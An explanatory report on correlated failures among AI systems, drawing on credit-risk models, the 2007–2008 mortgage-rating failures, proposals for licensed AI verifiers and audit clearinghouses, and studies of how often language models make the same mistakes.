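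1. Each system's score is √ρ · *z* + √(1 − ρ) · *e*. The state *z* is the same for every system that year, while *e* is the system's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The system fails if its score is below Φ⁻¹(*p*). The function Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For *p* = 5%, the threshold is −1.645, because 5% of the curve lies below that point.
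3. Once *z* is known, only *e* is left to chance. Solving for *e* gives the failure probability in that state:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ · *z*) / √(1 − ρ))

The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between two systems' hidden scores. If it is 0, the state has no effect and every year carries the same risk. As it approaches 1, the systems increasingly all fail or all survive together. With *p* = 5% and ρ = 0.3, the model gives the following:

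| State of the year | *z* | Failure probability of each system |
|---|---|---|
| Good: one year in six is better | +1 | 0.4% |
| Middling: half of all years are worse | 0 | 2.5% |
| Bad: one year in six is worse | −1 | 9.5% |
| Very bad: one year in 100 is worse | −2.33 | 33% |
| Extreme: one year in 1,000 is worse | −3.09 | 52% |

A 5% rating is correct as an average over all these years, although the risk is below 2.5% in half of them. In the worst 1% of years, at least about a third of the systems fail, which is six or seven of the insurer's twenty.

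The model assumes that the systems are independent once the state is fixed. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) uses the same assumption in a simulation of AI reviewers that fail as a group when two out of three get a case wrong. Without a shared fault, the group failed on less than 2% of unsafe tasks. When the reviewers shared a fault, such as the same false observation, the group failed on 82% to 99.6%, depending on the type of fault. The simulation shows how reviewers can seem independent until a shared fault appears, but not how often real reviewers have one.

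According to a Bank of England handbook, the one-factor model is the basis of the risk-weight formula in Basel II, a set of international rules on how much capital banks must hold, and firms also use the model in their own stress tests.

In Vasicek's example of how correlation affects the capital a bank needs, a lender has a large number of loans with a 1% default probability and a ρ of 0.4, and wants only a 0.1% chance of losing more than its capital. If total losses followed a bell curve, the lender would need to cover losses 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10% of the loans defaulting. In the model, it needs to cover 11.0 standard deviations, or about 32% of the loans defaulting.

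### Two kinds of correlation

The failure correlation *r* measures the correlation between actual failures, and it is usually much smaller than ρ, the correlation between hidden scores. The two are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1 in these models. With ρ = 0.3, *r* is about 0.10 for systems that fail 5% of the time and about 0.05 for systems that fail 1% of the time.

For the hospital's pair of scan readers, an analyst who estimated that ρ was 0.3 and used it in place of *r* in the two-system formula would calculate a 0.31% chance of joint failure, when the correct figure is about 0.06%.

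Even the correct *r* doesn't determine how likely it is that many systems in a large group fail together, because it only describes pairs. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991) gives the exact chance of any number of failures in the one-factor model by averaging the formula for independent failures over every possible state. The table below compares this model with a beta-factor model for twenty systems, with *p* = 5% and *r* of about 0.10 in both.

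| | No failures | Five or more | Fifteen or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 0.26% | Practically 0% |
| Beta-factor, β about 0.10 | 40% | 0.67% | 0.51% |
| One-factor, ρ = 0.3 | 55% | 4.6% | 0.02% |

The one-factor world is much more dangerous for an insurer that can't survive five failures, while the single shared cause is more dangerous for a government worried about losing nearly every system at once. Someone who knew *p* and *r* exactly, but nothing about how the systems were connected, couldn't tell which world they were in.

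### Why the bell curve can understate extremes

The one-factor model allows for bad years, but it still draws the hidden scores from a bell curve. As failures get rarer, two such scores become less and less likely to cross the threshold together. With ρ = 0.3, the chance that a second system fails, given that the first has failed, changes as follows:

| Separate failure probability | One-factor model | One shared cause with β = 0.10 |
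|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | At least 10% |
| 1% | 5.6% | At least 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | At least 10% |

Under the model, very rare failures are therefore almost independent. This may be reasonable for errors that arise from each product's own quirks, but it poorly describes a bad update to a language model, which may be very rare and still stop every product that uses it. Fitting ρ to data from ordinary years doesn't solve the problem, because those data contain little information about how systems behave in an extreme year. Mortgage securities later provided a costly example.

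One common remedy is to replace the bell curve with Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. This in effect multiplies all the scores in a year by the same random number, so a turbulent year makes all of them more extreme. Another remedy, used in the beta-factor model, is to add a separate probability that a single cause disables everything. Both remedies require an extra parameter that is hard to estimate because the relevant years are rare.

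Vasicek checked his formula against a more detailed model, which simulated losses on a real bank's 479 loans using fourteen common factors instead of one. He found that the formula fitted the tail of the simulated losses reasonably well. But because the losses were simulated, the check can't show whether real borrowers default together more often than either model predicts.

### What data can reveal correlation

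No amount of testing on one system can reveal *r*. In the insurer's example, each product fails 5% of the time whether the failures are independent or half of them come from a shared cause. A rater who tests one product for a century would see about five failures in either case.

Reactor data had a similar problem. According to the Commission's guide, a shared cause looks like an isolated failure when only one of the components it could affect is present. In one collection of records, more than half of the single-component failures had external causes, such as design or operator errors, that had disabled several components on other occasions.

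A rater can estimate *r* by giving many systems the same test and keeping the result for every item. Suppose two letter-drafting products each process the same 1,000 patient files, and each makes a serious mistake in 50 letters:

| | Product B correct | Product B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Product A correct** | 917 | 33 |
| **Product A wrong** | 33 | 17 |

If two products are each wrong on 5% of 1,000 files and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on about 2.5 files. If they are both wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors, *r*, is (0.017 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.3. The published ratings would show only that each product is wrong 5% of the time. For a larger group, the rater should also count the files that five products, or all of them, get wrong, since *r* alone doesn't determine those counts.

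Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, explains why such a number needs careful interpretation. Two models may fail on the same items simply because those items are hard. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files are confusing, and each product gets half of them wrong, independently of the other, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Both will be wrong on about 25 files, and *r* will be about 0.47, although only the difficulty of the files links their errors. Jo concludes that how much excess agreement a researcher finds depends on how they define independence and which models and items they include.

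Whether the two products share a fault or the files are hard, both get the same patients' letters wrong, so a hospital can't rely on the second product to catch those mistakes. The remedy does depend on the cause. Replacing one product with a different model might help if the two share a fault, but it will do little if the files are the problem. The estimate applies only to hospitals with a similar proportion of hard files.

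Item-by-item results have another limit: they can't show that two products will go down in the same outage. For that, someone needs dated records of failures across many systems. The Commission's guide gives a simple way to estimate β from such records for pairs of components. If *n*₁ incidents disabled one component and *n*₂ disabled both, then

β ≈ 2*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)

With 40 single failures and 5 double ones, β is 10/50, or 20%. But this estimate assumes that the plant tests both components each time. If the plant alternates between them, and checks the other only after finding a failure, the shared cause has had about twice as many chances to show up. The estimate then falls to *n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂), or about 11%. An AI insurer would have the same difficulty if it knew about incidents but not when each product had been in use.

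### How many independent systems a group is worth

Correlation also reduces the benefit of having many systems. If *n* systems have the same *p* and every pair has the same *r*, the variance of the share that fails in a year is

(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The first part is the variance for *n* independent systems, and the second is the penalty for correlation. Dividing *n* by the penalty, the same correction as for a test with near-identical letters, gives the effective number of independent systems:

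*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With twenty systems and an *r* of 0.3, the effective number is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. The hospital group's ten products would have an effective number of about 2.7 at the same *r*, so buying ten more would add only 0.3. However many systems a buyer adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 3.3.

The effective number describes how much the failure rate varies from year to year, but it can understate the risk of disasters. If three independent systems each have a 5% probability of failure, the probability that all three fail together is 0.0125%. But if a single shared cause produces an *r* of 0.3, the probability that all twenty of the insurer's products fail together is about 1.6%, over a hundred times as high. A buyer can use the effective number to judge whether another supplier adds much diversity, but not to decide how large a reserve to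 hold.

### When correlation matters little

A clinic that uses one AI product with no backup mainly needs to know how likely that product is to fail. If it fails on the same day as a product at a hospital in another city, the hospital's failure doesn't make the clinic's patients worse off, unless both sites need the same engineers to fix the problem.

Correlation also matters little when harms add up. Suppose each failure among the insurer's twenty products costs $10,000, however many others fail. The expected cost is then $10,000 a year at any value of *r*. With β = 0.5, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $200,000 in about one year in forty. An insurer with large reserves can absorb that loss, but one with only $100,000 couldn't pay it in full.

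*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type is less of a problem than critics have supposed. Critics often compare the practice to planting a single crop, which raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. The paper replies that a quick analogy with agriculture doesn't show that a single algorithm is bad. The analogy seems weak where each wrong decision does separate damage, but it is stronger where losing everything does more harm than the individual losses added together, as when a harvest fails and there is no other food to buy.

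The hospital group is closer to the second case. One department can work on paper for a week by borrowing staff from the others, but if six departments lose their products at once, none will have staff to lend.

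## What happened to credit ratings in 2007 and 2008, and what it implies for AI

Before 2007, banks turned many risky home loans into bonds with the highest rating, AAA. The safety of those bonds depended on how many borrowers would default together, so rating agencies could no longer judge each debt on its own. In 2007 the agencies began to downgrade the bonds in large numbers, and the losses helped cause the financial crisis of 2008. Both supporters and opponents of private AI auditors now cite the case.

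### How risky loans became AAA bonds

Suppose a bank has lent money to 1,000 home buyers. Instead of waiting thirty years to be repaid, it can move the loans into a separate legal entity, called a pool, and sell claims on the repayments to investors. If all the claims are equal, each is as risky as the average loan.

To make some claims safer, the bank divides them into layers, or tranches. The junior layer absorbs the first losses. Once it is used up, the next layer starts to lose money, and the senior layer loses money only when all the others are gone. Investors in the junior layer earn more interest because they take more risk. Bankers call a layered pool of debts a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

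Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two loans. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. The bank sells two $1 claims on the pair. The junior claim pays only if both borrowers repay, and the senior claim fails only if both default. The formula for two AI systems that fail together also works for two loans:

| Correlation between defaults, *r* | Junior claim fails | Senior claim fails |
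|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two risks add up to 20% in every row, so layering only moves risk from the senior claim to the junior one. It moves less risk as the correlation rises.

Larger pools of loans produce more claims that are safe. If three independent loans each have a 10% chance of default, the three claims on them fail with probabilities of 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two of the claims are safer than any of the loans.

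A bank can also pool the junior claims again. It takes one junior claim from each of two separate pairs of loans and sells a new junior and a new senior claim on them. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old junior claims fail. If all four loans are independent, the probability of this is 0.19², or 3.6%, so a claim made entirely from junior claims looks much safer than any of the loans. But if the four borrowers always default together, the new senior claim is exactly as risky as a single loan.

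Rating agencies had built their expertise on bonds from individual companies, which they could assess one at a time without estimating how correlated their defaults were. For a layered pool, they had to estimate the probability of each possible number of defaults.

### A simulation of forty pools

Coval and colleagues also simulated deals of a more realistic size, using these assumptions:

- There are 40 pools of 100 bonds each.
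- Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recover half the value of a bond that defaults.
- The correlation is 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and zero between bonds in different pools.
- In each pool, the junior layer takes losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the middle layer takes losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior layer takes the rest.
- A second deal pools the 40 middle layers and divides them into layers again.

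They then compared each layer's simulated chance of a loss with the default rates Fitch had calculated from the history of company bonds, and gave the layer the matching rating.

| | Rating |
|---|---|
| A single bond | BB+ |
| Middle layer of a pool | BBB− |
| Senior layer of a pool (88% of its value) | AAA |
| Middle layer of the second deal | AAA |
| Senior layer of the second deal | AAA |

BBB− is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and regulations barred many banks and other institutions from buying anything below it. Each bond in the pool fell just short of that grade. Yet after the pool was divided into layers, 88% of its value had the top rating. When middle layers were pooled and divided again, even a middle layer of the new pool had the top rating.

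Misunderstanding the correlation would be enough to change these ratings. If 0.20 were ρ, the correlation between hidden scores in the one-factor model, the senior layer of each pool would have about a 1.3% chance of a loss within five years, compared with about 0.1% for a AAA bond on Fitch's scale. The reported ratings instead fit a ρ of about 0.04. The 0.20 is probably the weight each bond's score gives to the shared state, which is √ρ in the one-factor model, so ρ would be 0.20², or 0.04.

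### How wrong the ratings were

According to Fitch's historical figures, 0.19% of AAA company bonds default within ten years. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA layers in CDOs built from mortgages and other consumer loans, and 31% of all the layers it had rated in such deals. Of 30 AAA layers in deals that the investment bank Merrill Lynch arranged in 2007, 27 fell below investment grade.

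The 14% is a rate of downgrades, which are revised forecasts, not missed payments. But a fall from AAA to junk is a very large revision. On Fitch's scale, the expected annual default rate rises from 0.02% to at least 1.07%, more than fifty times as high.

The error also affected many securities. Coval and colleagues report that about 60% of all layered products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of company bonds. By mid-2007, there were 37,000 of these AAA issues in the United States.

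### Wrong correlation or wrong default rates?

Correlation between mortgage pools is an obvious possible cause of the ratings failures. Homeowners in different cities depend on the same interest rates and the same national economy, so a nationwide fall in house prices can hurt every pool at once. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, Partnoy (2017) recalls that in the early and mid-2000s he criticised the models behind CDOs as crude and thought they did not adequately account for correlation.

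But the agencies could also have underestimated how often the average borrower would default. Many of the loans were of a kind that lenders had made mostly while house prices were rising. A borrower who can't pay in a rising market can usually sell the house and clear the debt, so the defaults recorded in those years were little help in predicting defaults in a falling market.

The forty-pool example can be used to compare the two errors. The following figures come from the one-factor model and assume that the second deal has the same 6% and 12% boundaries as the pools:

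| Difference from the simulation | Second deal's middle layer loses money | Second deal's senior layer loses money |
|---|---|---|
| None | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| ρ is 0.20, and all pools share the same good and bad periods | 11% | 9% |
| Bonds default at a rate of 10% instead of 5% | More than 80% | 16% |
| Both | 35% | 29% |

Doubling the default rate ruins the AAA middle layer even if the pools are independent. The average middle layer in the first round then loses about 9% of its value, but the second deal's junior layer covers only the first 6% of losses. Diversification can't prevent this because the average loss is already more than the junior layer can absorb.

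An investor who held only senior layers would have had more reason to worry about correlation than one who held middle layers. With the higher default rate, adding correlation nearly doubles the senior layer's risk, but it reduces the middle layer's risk from over 80% to 35% because losses are concentrated in bad periods.

The sizes of the two errors in the table are arbitrary, so the table can't show which error did more damage in 2007. The historical record can't fully settle this either, because one crisis is a single draw of the shared state. A nationwide wave of defaults could mean that the average default rate was always higher than the agencies thought, or that the average was right and the country had an unusually bad period.

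Coval and colleagues conclude that agencies could have justified most of the high ratings only if they had been extraordinarily confident in their estimates of how likely the underlying securities were to default and how likely they were to default together. The errors in both estimates had to be very small for the ratings to hold, because each round of layering magnifies them. A mistake too small to change the rating of a single bond can change the rating of a layer dramatically.

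### Did the agencies have a reason to get it wrong?

Agencies originally charged investors for ratings. In the 1970s they switched to charging the sellers of bonds, an arrangement called issuer-pays. By 2006 Moody's was getting 44% of its revenue from rating layered products and 32% from its traditional business of rating company bonds. An analyst who had insisted on a higher correlation would have reduced the supply of AAA bonds and, with it, the agency's income.

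Partnoy argues that regulation made the problem worse. Banks, insurers and pension funds needed bonds with high ratings to comply with the law, so a bond seller who paid for a rating was buying a "regulatory license" to sell to them, even if the rating was uninformative. An agency could therefore be inaccurate for years and still have clients.

There is some direct evidence that competition for clients affects ratings. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) cites research by Baghai and Becker, which found that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings and damaged its reputation, it won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

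Rating shopping, in which sellers choose the most lenient agency, seems a poor explanation for the losses on AAA layers, which caused the most surprise. If shopping were the explanation, AAA layers with a single rating should have done worse than those with several. One study of mortgage securities found much higher losses on layers with one rating, but only outside AAA.

Incentives could still have affected every agency at once without ratings shopping. No agency had a commercial reason to look for a higher correlation or a higher default rate, so an honest mistake that brought in fees could survive much longer than one that lost them. On this account, the wrong estimates caused the failure, and the issuer-pays model made them less likely to be corrected. Changing who pays would have removed an obstacle to better estimates, but raters would still have had little data on a national fall in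 house prices.

### The defence of issuer-pays

Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think-tank, thinks critics of the rating agencies have been too harsh. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, combined Moody's and S&P data on mortgage securities and CDOs that had ratings in 2006, and followed them for ten years. Even in these two markets, which the crisis hit hardest, securities with higher original ratings defaulted less often.

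A correct ranking can help an investor choose between two bonds, but it isn't enough for deciding how much money to set aside. If 10% of AAA bonds, 30% of A bonds and 60% of BBB bonds had defaulted, the ranking would have been perfect, but an insurer that had prepared for a default rate of 0.19% would have been ruined. The hospital group has both kinds of decision to make. It can use a ranking to pick a letter-drafting product, but to work out how many staff it needs in reserve, it has to know how often products will fail and how many will fail at once.

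Mandel argues that agencies can reasonably be expected to judge relative risk within one sector. But the sellers of layered products wanted ratings on the same scale as company bonds, so that they could sell to investors whose rules mentioned that scale. Coval and colleagues say the shared scale created "an illusion of comparability".

On the question of who should pay, Mandel compares issuer-pays with the two alternatives that he finds plausible:

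| Who pays or chooses | Advantage | Problem, according to Mandel |
|---|---|---|
| The seller pays an agency of its choice | Everyone can see the rating and criticise it | Agencies may compete by offering better grades |
| Investors pay | Agencies no longer depend on sellers | Investors want low ratings when they buy and slow downgrades afterwards |
| A central body assigns agencies at random for a fixed fee | Sellers can't shop | Agencies get the same work whether they are good or mediocre |

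He thinks two things keep issuer-paid ratings honest. First, agencies publish their methods and know that investigators will review their decisions after the next crisis. Second, investors adjust for bias. A 2019 study he cites found that bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but that buyers had demanded higher interest on them.

The argument from reputation is the weaker part of his case. It depends on investors noticing bad ratings and punishing them, yet he also writes that agencies can be judged on whether they follow their published methods but not on how their ratings perform, because nobody can foresee a recession or a pandemic. An agency that carefully followed its published method would pass his test even if the method assumed the wrong correlation.

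The rating agencies survived. The US Justice Department sued S&P and Moody's, accusing them of defrauding investors, and the cases were settled in 2015 and 2017 with no finding of fraud. Partnoy wrote in 2017 that the big agencies remained hugely profitable and that regulated institutions still relied on their ratings mechanically.

### Licensed private regulators for AI

In 2020 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments create a market for AI regulation. Governments would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licensed private regulators would develop ways to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch.

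The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, not on how strict they were. The government would test whether each one achieved the required outcomes, and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that didn't.

Clark and Hadfield treat rating agencies as a warning and draw three lessons from them:

- **Oversight.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission started approving agencies in 1973 without supervising them. A law of 2006 gave it more powers but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.
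- **Concentration.** There were ten approved agencies when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. Governments may have to limit how much of the market one regulator can have.
- **A credible threat.** So many laws and contracts referred to the agencies' ratings that withdrawing an agency's approval would have caused chaos. A licence that the government can't afford to revoke doesn't discipline anyone.

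The market for regulating frontier AI could easily be concentrated too. If only a few companies build the most capable models, there may not be enough clients to support several competing regulators, as Clark and Hadfield acknowledge.

They also describe a scheme that they find more hopeful. Five countries, including the US and Japan, accept a single audit of a medical device maker's quality management from any of 14 approved private auditors. Officials observe some audits to check the auditors' work. Manufacturers' participation rose from 222 at the start of 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. The scheme was popular, but it was too early to know whether it made devices safer.

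### Scholl against Freedman

Fathom, a US nonprofit, now promotes a version of this idea with licensed "independent verification organisations", a term that California's SB 813 also uses. Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, makes the case in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, written just after a Supreme Court decision that lets presidents dismiss the leaders of independent agencies without having to give a reason. Freedman concludes that nobody can insulate a regulator from politics, and that the government should "insulate the facts instead".

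Freedman wants to separate measuring how dangerous an AI system is from deciding what to do about it. Private verifiers would do the measuring, under standards set by Congress or federal rules, and would report to the government's testing centre. Elected officials would decide on fines and bans. Competition would reward the verifiers who are best at finding risks, and a verifier that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Freedman admits that accreditation can become a formality, but says people already know how to work on that problem.

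Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replied in July 2026 with *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, which calls the idea "catastrophically flawed" and uses rating agencies as its main example. The government had approved those agencies too. If an analyst at one agency refused to give a package of loans a AAA rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. An agency lost market share immediately if it refused, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened its survival.

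He expects AI verifiers to behave the same way, doing the minimum that the government requires and competing on speed and cost. Customers might not object. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because a fire could hurt them, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never bought it. Some AI buyers may therefore see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

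Freedman does not appear to have answered Scholl directly. In August he and Hadfield made a broader case for verifiers in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They point out that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. They compare verifiers with financial auditors but don't discuss rating agencies.

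The FRONTIER Act, which both of them support, partly answers Scholl. According to Fathom (2026), the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) also reports that companies training frontier models would have to submit to review, whereas developers opt in under the proposal Scholl described.

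Whether the threat of revoking a verifier's licence deters leniency depends on what triggers revocation. Suppose a verifier earns an extra $5 million a year in fees by being lenient and would lose $50 million if the government revoked its licence. If the government acts only after a disaster, and leniency has a 2% chance of leading to one each year, the expected penalty is $1 million a year, so leniency is profitable. If government testers instead recheck some of the verifier's work and have a 20% chance of catching leniency each year, the expected penalty is $10 million a year, which is more than the extra fees.

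Scholl's argument is therefore strong against a system that waits for failures in the field, especially when those failures are rare catastrophes, but weaker against the active testing that Clark and Hadfield had in mind. However, active testing requires a government body with enough money and expertise to repeat the verifiers' work, and a large part of the case for private verifiers is that government is short of that expertise.

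### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Another way to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors is to have someone else assign them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits. It would also oversee AI auditing firms directly, accredit them against minimum standards, and fund the system through fees from developers who opt in.

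The proposal directly addresses the incentive problem, because an auditor whose next job comes from the clearinghouse has little reason to please the developer. Pooling the fees also helps, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests doing this without a federal body, through an industry fund run by an independent nonprofit.

The clearinghouse would do less about wrong failure rates. Accreditation could exclude incompetent auditors, but a competent and impartial auditor may still put a product's yearly chance of a serious failure at 1% when it is really 3%. The proposal would do even less about correlation, because none of its four parts covers how failures in one developer's model relate to failures in another's. A clearinghouse that handled audits of many developers would be well placed to ask for comparable data on all of them, but it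 would need a mandate to do so. In the mortgage market of 2006, this design would have stopped banks from choosing their rating agency, but the assigned agency might still have used the same correlation.

Scholl has a different objection to assigning auditors at random, which reformers also proposed for credit rating agencies. He says random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. Mandel makes the same point about credit ratings, and adds that agencies might set ratings too low to avoid the embarrassment of later downgrades.

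But assignment does not have to be random. The clearinghouse could give more work to auditors with better records, which would restore some competition without letting developers reward leniency. It would need a way to tell which auditors were better. Mandel says a fair comparison of bond raters takes a whole credit cycle. For AI, the clearinghouse could plant faults in test models and count how many each auditor finds, though this would measure only how well auditors find faults that somebody already knows about.

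The opt-in fee is probably a bigger practical problem. A developer that expects a strict auditor can stay out, so the clearinghouse might mainly examine developers with little to hide. Compulsory participation would solve this but require a stronger law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI raters have very little data compared with the decades of it that credit rating agencies had. Fitch divides investment-grade bonds into ten grades, whose default rates range only from 0.02% to 0.75% a year. Over ten years, 0.19% of AAA bonds default, compared with 0.57% of AA+ bonds. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to follow about 4,100 bonds in each grade for ten years. Most of today's AI models will be out of use long before a study of that length could finish.

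AI also lacks an agreed equivalent of a default, which is what the credit rating agencies were trying to predict. Lenders rarely dispute whether a borrower paid on the due date. But if the letter-drafting product leaves out a penicillin allergy and a nurse notices before the letter goes out, one rater might record a failure, another a near miss, and a third nothing. The three could then report different failure rates for the same product, and different correlations between its failures and those of other products.

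The lack of data makes an AI rating less reliable than a credit rating, but it may also make people trust it less. Investors relied on AAA ratings partly because the ratings had a good record with corporate bonds over many years, and AI ratings have no such record. People could still come to rely on AI ratings if laws and insurance contracts begin to require particular ones, as financial rules did from the 1930s, and buyers start to treat a rating as permission to use a system instead of information about it.

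AI raters also don't yet grade pools of models. They grade one company, model or product at a time, and leave the buyer or insurer to combine the grades. A credit rating agency that rated a CDO had to state how safe the whole structure was, so the agency was responsible for the mistake about joint defaults.

An insurer can create layers without a bank. The insurer that covers twenty AI products and can pay for four failures in effect holds the junior layer. If it buys reinsurance for the fifth failure onwards, the reinsurer holds the senior layer. With the shared cause from the earlier example, the reinsurer would have to pay about once in 40 years, instead of once in 390 years if failures were independent. A reinsurer that based its price on the twenty separate ratings would charge far too little, even if all twenty were accurate.

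## How often AI models fail on the same things

An insurer that covers twenty AI products needs to know how often they will fail together, but nobody seems to have kept records of this. Researchers have instead given many models the same questions and compared their mistakes. The models usually share far more mistakes than they would if they failed independently. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much can be inferred from the overlap about serious incidents.

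### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose a rater gives two language models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions about medicines, each with four options. Each model answers 800 correctly, so both get the same grade.

| | If mistakes were independent | Found in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 13 | 72 |

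Error consistency is one measure of how much more often two models are both right or both wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. If each model is right on 80% of questions, independence would put this rate at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Here the actual rate is 84%. Error consistency is the excess over 68% as a share of the largest possible excess, which is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, it equals the failure correlation *r*.

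Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. But a nurse who compares two models' answers will notice an error if one model doubles a dose and the other halves it, but not if both double it. A second measure takes only the questions that both models get wrong and counts how often they give the same wrong answer. Here they give the same wrong answer on 72 of 120 questions, or 60%. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

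*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called CAPA. The models in the table give the same answer, right or wrong, to 79.2% of the questions. Independent models of the same accuracy would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² × 1/3, or 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.40. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that give nearly equal probability to the same two answers don't count as disagreeing completely when their top answers differ.

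These measures compare two systems at a time. For a larger group, a rater can count the inputs on which every system fails. In hiring and lending, the equivalent is the share of people every system rejects, which researchers call systemic exclusion. If one bank's software wrongly rejects someone, they can try another bank, but they will be rejected again if its software makes the same mistake.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

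In 2021, before today's chatbots, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a theory of what happens when many firms use the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), the theory is that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm but leave society worse off than if the firms had relied on less precise but independent evaluators.

Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, while each firm's own recruiters wrongly reject 12%. Two firms would each wrongly reject fewer good applicants by using the algorithm. But if both use it, the same 10% of good applicants get no interview at either firm. If the firms instead used separate recruiters who made independent mistakes, only 1.4% (0.12²) would miss out at both.

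Bommasani and colleagues (2022) and Toups and colleagues (2023) studied the people whom every system rejects. They examined the "component-sharing hypothesis" that systems with the same parts, such as a base model or training data, are more likely to give correlated results. Toups and colleagues reported that machine-learning systems already in use had homogeneous outcomes.

Raghavan has since questioned part of this argument. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, he and Brian Hedden doubt that using one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion.

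### Evidence from exams and job applications

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest test of the hypothesis so far. Using the published answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards, Kim, Garg and colleagues (a different Kim from the one in the Carnegie Mellon study) examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
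|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random picks would.

On Hugging Face, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to two models' agreement, and having the same base architecture added about 8. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. Agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

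In a third dataset, which was closer to real work, twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. Two models of average accuracy from different companies tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same way, with a correlation of about 0.65. Mistakes in the human ratings may explain some of this correlation, because if a person scores a good CV too low, both models will look too generous.

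Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion, but independent decisions would have prevented nearly all of it. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

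When the simulation let each firm hire only one person, applicants who got a job ended up, on average, with employers they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Among the options that used language models, the firms hired best with the latest model from each company. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this drawback.

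Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and similarity in 130 models. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that a company's reuse of its own work could not explain the result. Average similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subjects.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

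Errors in a test's answer key could make better models appear to share more of their mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, two models both give the truly correct answer to all 20, and their other mistakes are independent. If each model scores 70%, both will be marked wrong on 100 questions and will give the same answer to 47% of those. If each scores 95%, both will be marked wrong on only 21, nearly all of them questions with a bad key, and will give the same answer to 97% of those. CAPA rises from 0.06 to 0.39, although the models have no fault in common.

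Goel and colleagues chose benchmarks on which even the best models made many mistakes, which limits this effect. On an easier test, such as one that most frontier models answer almost perfectly, the effect could account for most of the agreement.

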